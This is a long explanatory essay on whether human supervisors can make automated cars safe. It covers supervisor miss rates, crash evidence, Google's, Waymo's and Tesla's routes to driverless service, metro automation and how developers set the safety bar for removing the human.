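Making the machine ten times more reliable helps only if the share of failures the supervisor misses rises less than tenfold. Since that share can't exceed 100 per cent, a machine that keeps improving will eventually become safer no matter what its supervisor does. In the table, this happens once the car fails less than once in a million miles, by which time the supervisor contributes nothing. If the supervisor still missed only 0.1 per cent of failures, the car that fails once in 100,000 miles would cause harm only once in 100 million miles.

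Nobody has shown that real supervisors get worse at the rate in the table. The laboratory experiments support the idea that they get worse, and Koopman's stop signs make it plausible, but the actual rate probably varies between systems. The formula also assumes that every missed failure does harm, though many would end in a near miss, and it leaves out the harm a supervisor causes by braking or swerving unnecessarily.

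It also treats all failures as equally easy to catch. A driver has time to correct a car that drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane, but he may be unable to correct a sudden swerve however closely he is watching. Koopman argues that such sudden misbehaviour is a design defect and that nobody should blame the driver for failing to correct it.

Poor supervision is hard to detect in normal use. If a car fails once every 100,000 miles, an employee who drives it 100 miles a day would encounter one failure in 1,000 days of driving, and an owner who drives it 10,000 miles a year would encounter one every ten years. Both get almost no practice at handling failures, and neither could tell from experience how many they would miss.

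### Crashes under supervision

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel was there to intervene, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up too late. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path correctly.

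The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the test driver's inattention as the probable cause. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its test drivers and for failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

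The crash shows that even test supervision, which should be the more reliable kind, depends on how the company manages it. An employee who is trained and paid to watch can still look at a phone, as Google had already seen in a trial with its own staff. One crash isn't enough to estimate the share of failures that test drivers miss.

In the United States, the main field evidence on user supervision comes from crash reports. A 2021 NHTSA order requires carmakers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla reported 236 such crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total so far, compared with 135 for March. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. Lambert matched one report to a crash in Maryland in which a Tesla turned left in front of an oncoming motorcycle, killing three people.

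These reports are evidence that supervised cars are involved in fatal crashes, but they don't establish how dangerous supervision is. The monthly total rose by about 75 per cent between March and July. Owners may have driven many more miles with the system on, or each mile may have become more dangerous, and we can't tell which without mileage data. Under the 30-second rule, the count also includes crashes in which the driver had already taken over.

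Tesla redacted the account of what happened in the four fatal crashes, as well as the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational domain. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the software failed or how long the driver had to respond. The reports also cover only crashes, so they leave out every failure that a driver caught. Researchers would need to count those failures to work out what share drivers miss.

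### Can supervision be made to work?

Strauch (2017) concluded that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved more than three decades later, despite extensive research and many accident investigations. Supporters of supervised systems can reply that few supervisors have had proper help. Developers can monitor supervisors, give them more time, shorten their shifts or train them, and some evidence supports each measure.

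A camera can follow the driver's eyes and detect a phone in his hand. Koopman wants the car to respond to inattention by alerting the driver, driving more cautiously until he recovers, and stopping safely if he doesn't. After a crash that investigators blame on inattention, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system detected the problem and whether the car responded. The Uber car in Tempe had a camera that recorded its driver looking down, but nothing alerted her.

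Drivers have found ways around monitoring. Some attached objects to the steering wheel to defeat sensors that check for hands, and others wore sunglasses or held a phone above the wheel so that a camera would register them as watching the road. Even an honest driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Riender Happee of Delft University of Technology, who led a European project on handing control back to drivers, said in Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017) that eye tracking can indicate attention but that his team had yet to prove it was usable in practice. Koopman's case for cameras rests on argument, not on a trial. The best evidence would come from comparing crashes per mile between similar cars with strict and lax monitoring.

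UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a Level 3 car more time. The car must check that the driver is available to take over, and after a takeover alert it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself, though it may start sooner after a severe failure. This fits the finding that drivers perform better when they have longer to take over. But Koopman thinks people who have mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to regain situation awareness. If he is right, some drivers could take hold of the wheel within ten seconds and still not understand the traffic.

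The automatic stop protects against a driver who does nothing, but not against one who takes over and makes a mistake. Even in a limited number of tests, Happee's team found that people did not always perform as required. The team was close to concluding that the car must always be able to resolve the situation if the driver doesn't take over. A car that could do this throughout its operational domain would meet the main requirement of Level 4, and its developer would no longer rely on the driver for safety.

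Shorter shifts are easy to arrange for test staff but not for an owner on a long motorway trip. Bainbridge's half-hour limit supports shorter shifts, though the driving evidence is mixed. Vasta and Biondi report three studies in which drivers' reactions slowed more quickly in Level 2 driving than in manual driving. In one, the difference appeared after 40 minutes. Other studies found signs of the opposite. The results support giving test drivers breaks but don't show how often.

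Training helps with some parts of the job. In the meta-analysis of takeovers, drivers responded faster once they had experienced one, so practice is likely to help test staff and might help owners too. Bainbridge thought fast responses required frequent practice on a realistic simulator. She also wanted trainers to teach general strategies, because they can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. She observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice at work and skills can fade over the years. But carmakers sell supervised systems to people who may not have read the manual. Practice at taking over would also not have been enough in Tempe, because the driver wasn't watching the road.

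Another approach is to give the person something to do. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at any level of automation. A carmaker could do this with shared steering, in which driver and software turn the wheel together. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is better than having the two take turns, but they conclude that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns in simple ones. Few experiments have compared the two methods directly.

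Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to keep its supervisor alert, because the supervisor would then stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision himself and also had to check the computer.

### A test to run before relying on a supervisor

The FAA standard requires designers to test automation in normal and failure modes, in realistic conditions and with representative users, before it goes into service. It also forbids systems so dependent on automation that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency. A developer could apply these rules to a supervised car.

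1. **List the failures that the supervisor must catch.** For each one, measure the time between the first visible sign and the last moment at which he could prevent harm. If a person can't respond in that time, the machine has to handle the failure itself.
2. **Set the pass mark in advance.** If the car fails once every 100,000 miles and the developer will accept one harm per 10 million miles, the supervisor may miss no more than 1 per cent of failures.
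3. **Recruit the right people.** A product for the public needs ordinary drivers, while a test fleet needs the staff who will actually supervise it. They should use the system for weeks before the test, with the same monitoring, alerts and shifts as in real service, so that they have time to become complacent.
4. **Stage a failure without warning.** This can take place on a closed track, with a second person ready to stop the car. Only each participant's first staged failure should count, because people respond faster after they have experienced one.
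5. **Record whether the person prevented the harm.** Reaction times are useful for finding out why he succeeded or failed, but the formula needs the share of failures missed.

The developer also needs to allow for chance. If every participant catches the failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true share missed is below about 3 divided by the number of participants. With 30 participants, the number in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, that limit is about 10 per cent. Supporting the 1 per cent in the example would take about 300 participants with no misses.

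That is expensive, and a developer whose system still fails every 1,000 miles can learn much of the same from real failures, provided trained staff supervise the system and the developer records every failure they miss. As the system improves, real failures become too rare, and the developer has to stage them instead. A pass applies only to the version of the software that the participants used. A much more reliable version will give supervisors less practice and more reason to trust it, so the developer has to repeat the test with people who have grown used to the new version.

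## Choosing a route: keep, shorten or skip the supervised stage

If ordinary owners fail a supervision test, the developer can't responsibly sell them a car that depends on their attention, but still has to get the car ready to drive without supervision. Even if owners pass, the developer may prefer to build a car that doesn't need them to supervise. Developers have four main routes and often combine them.

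- Sell a supervised product and improve it. Customers watch the machine while the company learns from their use. They must be able to catch the failures that remain.
- Skip user supervision but keep test supervision. Staff watch the machine until it can work alone, and customers get only the finished service. The company must be able to pay for years of testing.
- Start unsupervised in a very narrow operational domain and widen it. The domain must be simple enough for the machine as it is now, yet useful enough that someone wants the service.
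- Run the system silently beside a human and compare. The human does the work while the software records what it would have done. The comparison must reveal something about how the machine would perform in charge.

### Google's employee trial

The first commercial idea from Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, was a car that would drive itself on motorways while the owner watched the road. In a speech published by Waymo (2019), John Krafcik, who joined as chief executive in 2015, said the team called this product "AutoPilot". Dave (2017) reports in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that Krafcik also described it as a quick way to get on the market.

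Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how Google lent cars to employees who were not on the team to find out whether people would like the system. Each volunteer drove a Lexus to the motorway, merged manually, moved into a single lane and switched the system on. The volunteers had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They knew that cameras were filming them, and Krafcik said that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car.

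They all reported that commuting became less stressful and tiring. One woman said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But one man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. The cameras also filmed people texting and putting on make-up, and one driver fell asleep at about 90 km/h. Krafcik said that Google shut the project down after a few weeks of testing. Dave reports that within days of the driver falling asleep, the company decided to work only on cars that needed no human intervention.

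The trial is famous, but the published evidence from it is thin. None of these accounts gives the share of volunteers who stopped watching or reports whether anyone missed a failure. Krafcik mentioned dozens of volunteers. *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) attributes a figure of 140 employees to Chris Urmson, then the project's director, but this may include other tests. The company dated the trial to autumn 2012 in the 2015 article and to early 2013 in Krafcik's speech. Retellings have exaggerated the volunteers' behaviour. Driverless, a technology site, wrote that employees often climbed into the back seat and watched videos, whereas Google described one man looking for a laptop.

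The trial is most useful as evidence that rules don't reliably keep drivers watching the road. The volunteers worked for the company, had signed a promise and could lose the car, yet some of them stopped watching within weeks. A customer who has bought the car has less reason to obey. The trial is weaker evidence against modern driver monitoring, because none of the accounts mentions an alert for inattentive drivers.

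Google's volunteers had to watch the road, as at Level 2, but Krafcik concluded from the result that calling drivers back with an alert, as at Level 3, was also unsafe. He said it was hard for them to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". The inference is reasonable, and some of the takeover experiments support it, but the accounts don't report how well the volunteers responded to alerts.

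Google had another reason for changing its plan besides its volunteers' inattention. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, told a Senate committee that the company also wanted to serve people without a driving licence. A car that its user must supervise is useless to a blind person, so Google might have made the same decision even if all its volunteers had paid attention.

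### From test drivers to driverless taxis

Google gave up on having users supervise its cars in 2013 but kept test drivers in that role for years afterwards. It built a small prototype for driverless use, and Urmson (2015) announced in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that a few of these cars would leave the test track that summer. Later in 2015 the company completed what it calls the world's first fully autonomous ride on public roads, in Austin, Texas, but this was an exception. In March 2016, Urmson told the senators that all 56 of Google's vehicles had test drivers aboard. The prototypes had removable steering wheels and pedals so that the test drivers could take over.

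Waymo began carrying invited members of the public in April 2017 and started small-scale tests with nobody behind the wheel the same year. It opened a public ride-hailing service around Phoenix in December 2018. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that the company's first fully autonomous commercial service began in 2020 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. That was seven years after the change of plan and 11 years after the project started.

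Waymo had therefore combined two routes by using test drivers and then removing them first in an easy place. Dolgov described Chandler as a domain of medium to low complexity, where the team could learn to build, evaluate and run a whole service around the clock. Waymo then collected data across the United States, changed its hardware, rebuilt its software around larger AI models and deployed the result in the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix, rather than expanding street by street from Chandler. Dolgov called this a "big discontinuous jump". A company that starts in a narrow domain may learn a great deal about running a service but still need a different system for a wider domain.

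Waymo has kept some of the same caution when adding new conditions. It planned to carry employees before members of the public on its first driverless motorway trips in Phoenix, according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*. The employees were to ride as passengers, so the plan limited who was exposed to an unproven service but did not bring back a supervisor.

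Waymo expanded slowly at first. Dolgov said it took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to serving public riders in four cities. In early 2026 it opened to riders in four new cities on one day. By then it had about 3,000 cars and was giving roughly half a million rides a week. Few companies have a parent as rich as Alphabet to pay for such a slow start.

### The case for going through the stages

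A carmaker that needs income sooner has good reasons to sell a supervised car. S&P Global reports that advanced Level 2 systems can offer many Level 3 features with less hardware and at lower cost. Customers also benefit before the driverless version is ready. Google's volunteers liked being driven to work, and supervised cars can give millions of people that experience.

Customers also drive far more miles than a test fleet. Google had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode by March 2016, after seven years. For illustration, 100,000 customers who each used a carmaker's system for 10,000 miles a year would drive a billion miles in one year. If a dangerous situation arose once every 10 million miles, Google's fleet would probably never have met it, while the carmaker's customers would meet it about 100 times a year, on all sorts of roads. The carmaker would benefit only if its cars recorded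 the situation and sent back the data.

Dolgov doubts that data of this kind is enough. He said that engineers can train an existing AI model that handles images and text to produce a path for the car, and that the result drives well in ordinary conditions but remains orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. A model that has only imitated recordings has not been trained on situations that its own actions create, so Waymo also trains its software in closed loop, meaning that the software acts in a simulator, the simulated traffic reacts, and a separate model called the critic evaluates the result.

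A supervised product can do without much of this, because a person is there to handle the rare cases. Its maker could improve it for years without building the parts that matter most once that person is gone. Dolgov considers driver assistance and full autonomy two different problems for this reason, as Templeton did in 2016. Dolgov, who runs a company that bet against moving from the first to the second, accepts that some of the work carries over and does not rule out the move, but he calls it "a qualitative jump".

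Supporters of gradual automation hope that supervised cars will make the public comfortable with driverless ones. Google's trial suggests this can happen quickly. Urmson recalled a Porsche owner who thought the project was "stupid" and later did not want to give the car back. But Krafcik saw this growing trust as the problem, because the owner of a supervised car still has to watch the road.

### Tesla's removal of the human

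Tesla is the main example of a company that sold a supervised product first. It released its Autopilot software in 2015, and owners of its current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are still responsible for the car. Customers had been supervising Tesla's software for about ten years when the company opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025.

Tesla still added human supervision for testing. Its Austin service began with about a dozen cars and a human monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor sat in the passenger seat. In December, Tesla began testing cars with nobody inside. Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that passengers could ride in "a few" of the cars without a monitor from 22 January 2026.

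The number of those cars stayed tiny for months. At the end of March, Electrek (2026) estimated from sightings that only four to eight cars were running without a monitor, and reported that Tesla still supervised them remotely. By then, the overall service area in Austin had grown from 20 to about 245 square miles.

So Tesla limited its early risk mainly through the number of cars, whereas Waymo had relied more on an easy location. A company with a small fleet learns about rare faults more slowly. Suppose six cars each drive 100 miles a day and the software has a dangerous fault that appears once every 100,000 miles. The fault would appear about once in five and a half months. With 1,000 cars, it would appear every day. A small fleet limits the total harm, but the risk to each passenger per mile is the same, and the company may expand before it has seen the fault.

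Tesla expanded quickly from the summer. The industry publication Understanding Robots put its driverless fleet in Texas at around 25 cars in April. Tesla then removed the monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the company announced a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and one million on 3 September. In September, Tesla also began carrying the public in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

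Texas keeps a register of automated vehicles, which gives a rough idea of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla vehicles on the Texas register | Of which Cybercabs |
|---|---|---|
| End of July | 181 Model Ys | – |
| About October | 578 | 158 |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 773 |

The July and October figures come from Understanding Robots, and the November figures from Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). In November, Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register and around 4,000 nationwide. A registered car may not be carrying passengers, and a registered Model Y may still have a monitor aboard. The Cybercabs are better evidence of Tesla's intentions, because an employee could not drive one like an ordinary car.

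The Cybercab reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and Tesla planned to deliver the first privately owned Cybercabs in December. On 2 December, Tesla claimed that its taxi service had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this total included supervised driving.

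Location also determined the route. In the autumn of 2026, California still required a safety driver behind the wheel, so Tesla ran a supervised service in San Francisco and an unsupervised one in Austin. Most of its taxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

Tesla's progress suggests that a driver-assistance company can move to cars without drivers. Whether the move was safe depends on crash data. The progress also does not show that customer supervision was an effective shortcut, because Tesla took just over ten years from its first Autopilot release to its first public ride without a monitor, and Waymo took 11 from the start of its project to its Chandler service. The comparison is rough, because AI improved greatly between 2020 and 2026, and Dolgov thinks Waymo could not have succeeded with the technology of 2015.

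### Running the system silently

Before letting software drive, a developer can install it in a car that a person is driving. The software receives the sensor data and works out what it would do, but cannot control the car. Engineers then look for cases where the software would have acted differently from the driver. If the driver braked for a cyclist and the software would have carried on, the software probably has a fault. If only the software would have braked, either it raised a false alarm or the driver missed a hazard and avoided a crash by luck.

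Comparing the software's output with what a human driver does adds almost no risk, and the driver stays in practice because he does all the driving. He should not see the output, or he might start to rely on it. A carmaker can also run the comparison in customers' cars, which gives it the wide coverage of a supervised product without asking anyone to supervise.

Silent running is limited because the recording follows the human's choices, not the software's. Suppose the software would have changed lanes two seconds before the driver did. The recording cannot show whether the lorry behind would have slowed down, or what would have happened next. Engineers have to simulate the rest, so their conclusions depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Silent running is therefore good for checking whether the software saw a pedestrian, but much weaker for checking whether it can get through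 a busy junction. It works best where the machine's recommendation does not change the case, as with an X-ray.

### The case for Level 3

At Level 3, the human supervises for less time but is still needed. German carmakers have been withdrawing their first Level 3 systems, but S&P Global reported in April 2026 that carmakers from China to North America had publicly confirmed that they intend to build such systems. General Motors, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off driving from 2028, beginning with an electric Cadillac. In December 2025, China's industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 models for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing.

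This is attractive because it gives the owner some of his time back without requiring the maker to handle every situation on the commute.

Audi defended the safety of Level 3 in about 2017, when it was preparing a Level 3 system for its A8 saloon. A spokesman told the site Driverless that the car would drive itself in traffic jams and would never require the driver to take back the wheel immediately. He argued that under those conditions the driver would hardly care whether the system was Level 3 or Level 4. But suppliers told the same site that most carmakers planned to skip Level 3, because an emergency can leave less than a second to react.

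Both views can be right, depending on the speed. A car in a traffic jam can stop in its lane without much danger because the traffic around it is already slow. UN Regulation 157 now allows Level 3 at up to 130 km/h with automated lane changes. A driver normally gets ten seconds to respond, and in that time a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The car has to deal with anything that happens over that distance, and stopping in its lane is far more dangerous at the higher speed.

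Low-speed Level 3 is also hard to sell. S&P Global puts the price of the early systems at €6,000 to €7,000, and they regularly switched themselves off. Drivers wanted a car that could take over the long, fast part of the journey. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors, stronger computers and better AI tools to make later Level 3 systems more viable, and BMW has said it would return to Level 3 if it found a business model. But Level 3 at 130 km/h is so close to Level 4 that a carmaker that achieves it may decide to go on to Level 4.

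### Why metros could remove the driver

Metro operators have been taking drivers out of trains for decades. They use five grades of automation.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive on sight | Street tram |
| 1 | Guards against errors such as passing a red signal | Start and stop the train, work the doors, handle emergencies | Conventional metro |
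| 2 | Starts, drives and stops the train | Sit in the cab, close the doors, watch the track, handle emergencies | Victoria line, London |
| 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | Ride aboard, work the doors, drive in an emergency | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | Runs the whole train, including the doors | None needed aboard | Dubai Metro |

Operators can stay at Grade 2, a supervised stage, indefinitely. The Victoria line opened with automatic driving in 1968 and still has a person in every cab. That person's job is more workable than supervising a Level 2 car, because they close the doors every couple of minutes and so never spend an hour just watching.

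Paris went further on Line 1, one of its busiest. The line had run semi-automatically, with drivers in the cabs, since the 1970s. The operator fitted platform doors at every station and introduced the first unattended trains in November 2011. They shared the line with trains that had drivers until December 2012, when the last driver left. The line therefore went from grade 2 to grade 4, skipping grade 3. Nuremberg had converted its U2 line in a similar way by 2010, and Sydney opened its new metro lines at grade 4.

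The jump was easier because metro engineers could remove many of the hazards that the driver watched for. Tunnels and fences keep most people off the track, and platform doors prevent passengers from falling in front of a train. Road vehicles share streets with pedestrians, so their software has to recognise hazards such as a child running into the street.

Stopping is also much simpler for a train. It doesn't need to be steered, and when it stops, the signalling system holds back the train behind it. Many lines keep the equipment that prevents collisions separate from the equipment that drives the train, so an error in the driving equipment does not by itself remove that protection. The operator also controls the track, the trains and the staff, and can test the whole line at night, whereas nobody has that kind of control over a public road.

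Even so, a metro is never perfectly closed. In Taichung, Taiwan, in 2023, a construction crane fell onto the track in front of a stationary driverless train, which then set off and hit it. Staff reported the crane, but the control centre needed 20 seconds to apply the emergency brakes remotely. In Delhi, during a trial in 2017, a train crashed through a depot wall because its brakes did not come on by default. The line still had drivers, so it could delay removing them, and it kept them until 2024.

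Human fallback has also failed on metros. In Shanghai in 2011, two trains collided after a power failure disabled the signalling and staff broke the rules for running trains by hand. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver was sent to move a train after a computer failure and drove it the wrong way into another train. Each collision injured more than 200 people. Two accidents can't show which approach has the lower accident rate, but they are good reasons to design a system that can wait safely for help instead of one that needs someone to drive it when something fails.

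Main-line railways have automated more slowly than metros because they have level crossings, animals and fallen trees, and engineers can't enclose thousands of kilometres of track. A robotaxi district resembles a main line more than a metro, since the developer can choose quiet streets and good weather but can't keep pedestrians out. A developer who uses the metro argument needs a closed domain, which physically excludes some hazards, rather than one that is only narrow and has fewer kinds of hazard.

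### Matching the route to the system

A slow delivery robot on a private campus can start unsupervised, because it can stop almost anywhere and a mistake at walking pace will rarely injure anyone. A driverless lorry on public motorways is a much worse candidate, because it can kill several people at once and may have nowhere safe to stop. Its developer should keep trained staff aboard until the lorry can bring itself to safety. If the staff can't catch its failures in time, the developer should return to silent running and the test track.

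A developer can use the table to rule out routes before comparing their costs. A system should meet every condition in a route's row before taking that route. If it meets the conditions for several routes, it can take them one after another.

| Route | Cost of a failure | Width of the domain | Ability of the supervisor | Ease of a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a supervised product and improve it | Low enough to accept the failures that customers miss | Wide or narrow | Ordinary customers can catch failures for as long as they use it | May be hard, if the customer has time to act |
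| Shorten supervision by keeping the user on call (Level 3) | Limited, as in slow traffic | Narrow, with limits the system can detect early | Ordinary customers can take over well after an alert | Easy enough for the system to stop if the user does not respond |
| Skip user supervision but keep test supervision | May be high, if staff can prevent the harm | Wide or complex | Trained staff can catch failures, even if customers cannot | May be hard at first, but the system must manage it before staff leave |
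| Start unsupervised and widen the domain | Low, or kept low by slow speeds and barriers | Very narrow, preferably closed | No supervisor needed | Easy throughout the domain |
| Run silently beside a human | May be very high, because the system controls nothing | Any domain in which people already do the task | The person can do the whole task unaided | Not needed until the system takes control |

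## Setting the safety bar for removing the supervisor

A robotaxi company with test drivers in its cars must eventually decide whether the cars are safe enough without them. If it sets the standard only after seeing the test results, it will be tempted to accept whatever it has achieved. It should therefore write down its acceptance criteria first. These are the conditions a system must meet before release, and together they form the safety bar.

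### Four candidate bars

Suppose that human drivers in one city average four injury crashes per million miles. Sober, attentive drivers average two, and the company's test cars, with a trained employee ready to brake, average one. The table uses these illustrative figures to compare four safety bars.

| Bar | Highest injury rate allowed, per million miles | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average human driver | Just under 4 | A car almost twice as dangerous as an attentive driver |
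| As good as a careful and competent driver | 2 | A car that crashes twice as often as the supervised test car |
| At least as safe as the present arrangement | 1 or 4, depending on the arrangement | A car that changes nothing for the worse overall |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No single rate | Any remaining risk that reviewers judge reasonable, hazard by hazard |

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A careful driver who switches to a car that drives only slightly better than average may nearly double his own risk.

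When a company compares its driverless cars with the present arrangement, the safety bar depends on which arrangement it means. If it means the ordinary taxis its robotaxis would replace, the software has to be as safe as a human driver. If it means its own supervised cars, the software alone has to be as safe as the software and the employee are together. This second bar could keep employees aboard for years after the software alone has become safer than human drivers.

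Industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Reviewers estimate how likely and severe the harm from each hazard is, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A car with an excellent average safety record would still fail if it had a known fault that made it ignore level crossings. The weakness of this bar is that someone has to decide which risks are reasonable, and that person often works for the company developing the car.

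### What "careful and competent" means

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Driverless cars could meet the first aim without meeting the second. If they crashed less often per mile but drew millions of passengers off trains, road deaths could still rise.

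According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark that already applies to human drivers. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to set the bar for automated vehicles at the level of careful and competent human drivers, and no higher. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that a stricter British rule would add to international requirements and delay cars that might save lives.

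When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents favoured it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher one, calling it unambitious for machines that do not drink or get tired. In six public workshops, participants were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's, though they often found its wording ambiguous.

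Careful and competent driving can be defined by describing behaviour. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on people who qualify to train as driving examiners. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that finds an empty parking space and then parks across two without hitting anything, which no examiner would call competent. They propose setting thresholds for each skill from data on good driving, because they doubt that national crash statistics can show a net safety gain before deployment.

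The British draft also sets its standard in terms of behaviour. Assessors can check a vehicle against its ten principles, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather, before release. The draft has no numerical target because Britain has too few driverless cars to produce statistically significant results in the near future, and because crash counts are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

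The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That inference is weaker for software than for people. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can fairly assume that the learner recognises pedestrians in general. Software might stop for every pedestrian in the test and later fail to recognise one pushing a bicycle, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

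### Waymo's twelve criteria

A company that adopts absence of unreasonable risk as its safety bar has to say what its reviewers will examine. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The criteria fall into roughly five groups.

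The criteria for system engineering are system safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation. Engineers list what could go wrong, from a broken sensor to foreseeable misuse by a passenger, and estimate how likely each problem is and the worst harm it could plausibly cause. They must reduce every risk that exceeds its target. They also assess how hard it would be to attack the car's computers and what damage an attack could do. Each system requirement has an explicit test, and if the system fails one, reviewers assess the risk of leaving that requirement unmet.

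Two criteria deal with predicted collisions. Collision avoidance testing exposes the software to sudden dangers created by other road users. For predicted collision risk, analysts estimate collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare them with an adjusted human benchmark. They combine real collisions with simulations of what would have happened in near misses. They also check whether a new release is worse than the previous one at anything.

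Some of Waymo's criteria cover driving behavior that crash statistics can miss. For impeded progress, Waymo sets target rates for how often its cars stop improperly, drive too slowly or become stranded, and pays particular attention to places near fast roads. For compliance with the rules of the road, engineers turn traffic law into testable requirements. Another criterion covers encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, and reviewers examine notable encounters individually as well as the rates.

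For severe cases, analysts check how the software performs in situations with a high potential for injury, and how often they still discover new kinds. If new kinds turn up every week, the list is probably far from complete. The other criterion in this group, conservative severity estimates, applies to software bugs. Reviewers grade a bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, so if a car drifts into an empty oncoming lane, they grade the bug as if there had been oncoming traffic.

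The last two criteria, risk management and field safety, continue to apply after launch. Any individual risk that stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it is escalated and given a deadline. Staff monitor the deployed cars for new dangers and can suspend all or part of the service.

The experts responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. It can also approve a release for a limited number of miles, for clear weather only, or for one city before another. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target to fit the results. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has blocked a deployment.

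All of these people work for Waymo, including the separate team that writes the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want the industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo considers before a release, but not what results would lead it to stop one.

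Other developers have not solved the problem either. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They combined formal requirements, measurements and engineering experience, but reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough". Two said that time and resources influence how much testing gets done. Seven of the nine were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they may not represent the industry. Their answers are still a good reason to set the bar before a launch date adds pressure.

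### The model driver in Waymo's collision tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a good driver in terms that engineers can simulate. This imaginary reference driver is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict (NIEON), which means sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. No real driver is like that all the time, because everyone sometimes glances at a mirror or reaches for something.

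The engineers first build a library of conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light or a car cutting in. They draw on police records, dashcam footage and data from their own test cars. They recreate many of these on a test track and use the sensor recordings in simulation, where they can change the speeds and positions of the other vehicles to make a crash more likely.

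They then work out what the model driver would do. His response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. A car that swerves suddenly has a short ramp-up time, so the model driver responds to it faster than to one that drifts across gradually. The intercept and slope come from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering the intercept makes the model driver quicker and the test stricter. At 50 km/h, taking 0.2 seconds off gives it almost three more metres to brake or steer.

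The simulation runs braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever ends best as the model driver's response. This gives the model driver an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose one without knowing the outcome. In an earlier study of reconstructed fatal crashes, putting the model driver in the place of the road user who had to respond prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk.

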